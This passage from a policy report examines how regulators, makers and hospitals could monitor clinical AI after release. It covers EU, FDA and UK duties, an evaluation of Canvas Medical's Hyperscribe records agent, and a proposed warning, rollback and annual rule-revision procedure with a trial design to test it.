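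| Great Britain | Similar duties and deadlines for makers since June 2025 | Changes for generative AI, under discussion |
| International | None | Draft framework of April 2026 |

In its 2025 draft, the FDA suggests that makers explain in their applications how they will detect changes in performance, release corrections and inform users. The guidance would not be binding even when final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA plans to draft separate guidance on generative AI, the subject of its August discussion paper.

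In the EU, Article 72 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 26 will require organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to monitor them and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a hospital has reason to think a system is dangerous, it will have to stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. US hospitals have no equivalent federal duty to monitor the AI they use.

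The EU's Medical Device Regulation already partly addresses gradual decline. Makers must choose a statistical method in advance and report any statistically significant rise in minor incidents that could change the balance of benefit and risk. The extra delays in the brain-scan example could trigger such a report, but only if hospitals tell the maker about them.

Under the clinical safety standard of England's health service, a hospital that installs health software must appoint a clinician responsible for the software's safety and keep a log of hazards. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox where makers and officials work out how to test and regulate new products. One of the first products in the sandbox was a service for monitoring AI across hospitals. US and UK officials discussed rules better suited to generative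 AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has tried to describe how the work should be divided. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) places the legal responsibility for monitoring on the maker, but recognises that the maker may depend on hospitals for much of the data. It encourages makers to:

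- log the model version with every output;
- decide in advance what decline will prompt an investigation, including in subgroups of patients;
- be able to return to an earlier version;
- investigate if doctors often override the software, even when the model seems to be working normally.

The draft states that it is neither regulation nor guidance, so each country can decide how much of it to use.

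*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, written mostly by Google employees, proposes a similar division. Developers would track drift and the system's stability, while hospitals would check whether staff can use it safely. This makes sense because each would monitor what it can see. But in the brain-scan example, the developer would need the hospitals' results to detect the decline, so the two jobs can't be entirely separate.

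### Models that hospitals build themselves

Some hospitals' models have no outside maker. The University of Michigan team built its own infection model, for example. A hospital that used such a model for treatment would be both maker and user, so it would hold all the data and could repair or stop the model without asking anyone.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that three experts support the plan, but Congress has not enacted it.

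UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes an imbalance in which researchers may face more scrutiny than a health records software vendor that deploys an equivalent model. A separate framework could correct this. A full commercial application is also hard to justify for a model that only one hospital will use and can switch off at any time. However, an academic hospital has its own reasons to overlook failure, such as protecting a research team's reputation. The framework would therefore need some outside review and a rule for what happens when a second hospital wants to use the model.

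### An AI agent in patients' records

The best-documented example of continuous oversight so far involves a company and its customers, but no regulator. Hyperscribe, made by Canvas Medical, transcribes a doctor's appointment, identifies what needs recording, fills in the details and creates entries in the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. The company logs each stage separately so that engineers can find where an error began.

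*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved Hyperscribe. Clinicians could comment while they worked, and left 107 comments between September and December 2025. One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Engineers traced this error to vague instructions about who was speaking, so they rewrote the instructions and switched to a better transcription service. Complaints about this kind of error then fell to two.

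Canvas Medical tests each change before release on 823 cases, 736 from real appointments and 87 synthetic. Twenty clinicians wrote checklists of what a good record should contain, and software scored each new version against them. The median score was between 83% and 84% for the first four versions. It rose to about 95% with the fifth, which used newer foundation models, and stayed about the same for the last two. The company's own changes to the instructions and data formats had therefore barely affected the score, while newer models from outside suppliers made a large difference. A supplier's next update could also lower the score, which is a good reason to run the tests every time.

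Technical monitoring showed that 6.6% of attempts to write a record hit an error, but automatic retries recovered most of them, so 99.6% finished. A finished record can still be wrong. In the fifth version, the median score was 95%, but a quarter of the scores were 81% or lower, and the spread was wide enough that roughly one record in ten may have scored close to zero.

The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the process works, but it is weak evidence because those percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and the clinicians who commented may have been unusually keen users. The study also had no comparison group and did not measure harm to patients. Four of the nine authors, including the lead author, work for Canvas Medical.

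Computing for the tests cost about $25,000, or $3,600 per version. The clinicians spent 919 hours on the project, including training, and their time was worth about $92,000 at the roughly $100 an hour implied by the paper's figures. A company can reuse most of that work for later versions, so many companies can afford to test every update, though a small hospital that built its own tool may not be able to.

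### A procedure for changing the rules

Canvas Medical's process improves one product. Adaptive governance would also use findings from many products to revise what regulators require, following a procedure that everyone knows in advance. For the brain-scan software, it could work like this:

1. Before release, the maker and the regulator agree on what to measure and what result will trigger action. The 20 hospitals pool their counts each month, and 30 or more missed bleeds out of 400 count as a warning. If the software still finds 95% of bleeds, this gives a false alarm about once every four years. If it finds only 90%, the chance of a warning in the first month is about 96%.
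2. After a warning, the maker has ten working days to investigate. It checks the data feeds, the software version, the scanners and the mix of patients.
3. Meanwhile, hospitals restrict the software. They might stop using it on scans from the updated machines and read those in order of arrival. If the software itself has changed and the fault remains unexplained, they return to the previous version.
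4. The maker sends the same short report to the regulator and to every hospital that uses the product. It states what happened, which versions and machines were involved, how many scans the software had read, and what the maker did.
5. Once a year, the regulator reviews the reports on all similar products. If scanner updates caused several failures, it requires makers to retest their software after each such update. If a required check has found nothing useful in three years, the regulator drops it.

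Parts of this procedure already exist. A maker can set thresholds and plan a rollback, and an FDA change control plan can cover the repair. European makers have to report significant trends. Recall notices and databases make some findings public, but usually late and without the number of patients or scans needed to calculate an error rate.

Yearly revision of requirements is still mostly a proposal. US car regulators have come close, amending their 2021 order on crash reports several times, including in June 2025. But they did so at their own discretion, not through a fixed procedure that companies could plan around.

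### Staff, independence and predictability

Regulators may not have enough staff to run such a system. If 1,500 devices each tracked five measures, and each measure gave a false alarm once every four years, there would be nearly 1,900 false alarms a year. The FDA could not investigate them all, but it could let makers investigate first and then review only the alarms that led to a restriction or remained unexplained after ten days. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, likewise wants oversight concentrated where it matters most. Fees could pay for more staff. In an article from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a contributor named Bergman proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to certify clinical AI that acts autonomously.

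If makers investigate first, however, they also decide what the regulator hears. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, scrapped a planned network of laboratories that would have tested products independently. Critics said the group's leaders came from large organisations such as Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, which could use the laboratories to control who entered the market. Makers also worried about their intellectual property. A cheaper safeguard would be to send the monthly counts to the maker and to the regulator or another independent body at the same time, so that the maker couldn't hide a warning, though it could still explain it badly.

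Hospitals may hesitate to report problems if doing so makes them look worse than hospitals that report none. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar rule could protect hospitals and makers that report problems early. Regulators could also question large users that go a long time without reporting any.

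Small hospitals can't be expected to employ statisticians, but the maker or a regional organisation could do the analysis. To supply the data, hospitals would only need to record the time, the software version, its output and the radiologist's finding, and software could send most of this automatically. They would still need someone available day and night with the authority to switch the product off.

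The cost to small makers is a harder problem. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by lawyers, argues that the FDA's rules covering a product's whole life favour large vendors, speed up consolidation, and leave it unclear who is liable when an adaptive system causes harm. Canvas Medical's costs suggest that testing need not ruin a small company, although the company would also have to pay for hospital connections and incident investigations. Regulators could reduce the burden by providing shared test cases and a common report format, and by requiring less of products that can do little harm.

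Companies also need to know what the rules will be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the FDA that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Companies could still plan for requirements that change every year if regulators revised them on a fixed date, published their reasons and gave a year's notice. Regulators could keep their emergency powers for urgent dangers. The current system isn't very predictable, since the FDA's draft guidance was still unfinished 21 months after it came out.

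### Testing the whole chain

Researchers could test the procedure without waiting for a disaster. They would recruit about 50 AI products, each in use at several hospitals, and randomly assign half to the full procedure. The rest would stay under the existing duties. Randomising products is better than randomising hospitals because a hospital that receives a warning may pass it on to one in the comparison group.

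The researchers would then plant a fault in a shadow copy of each product and measure how long the hospital, the maker, the regulator and the other hospitals took to find out. A small group of officials would know about the experiment and stop any unnecessary recall. The main result would be the share of faults that led every affected hospital to take the right action within 60 days. If that share were 30% under the existing duties and 70% under the new procedure, about 24 products in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

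The trial should also count false alarms, hours of staff time and occasions when a hospital switched off a product that was working properly. Without those figures, a system that reacted to everything would look best. The trial would show where warnings fail to lead to action, but finding out whether patients were healthier would take a much larger study.

The annual revision of requirements would need its own test. A regulator could apply a new requirement to a randomly chosen half of similar products a year before the rest, then compare how often and for how long the products in each group failed. State sandboxes might be a practical place to start. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that US states are setting them up quickly while federal regulation stalls. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Hughes that the industry's biggest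 obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work.
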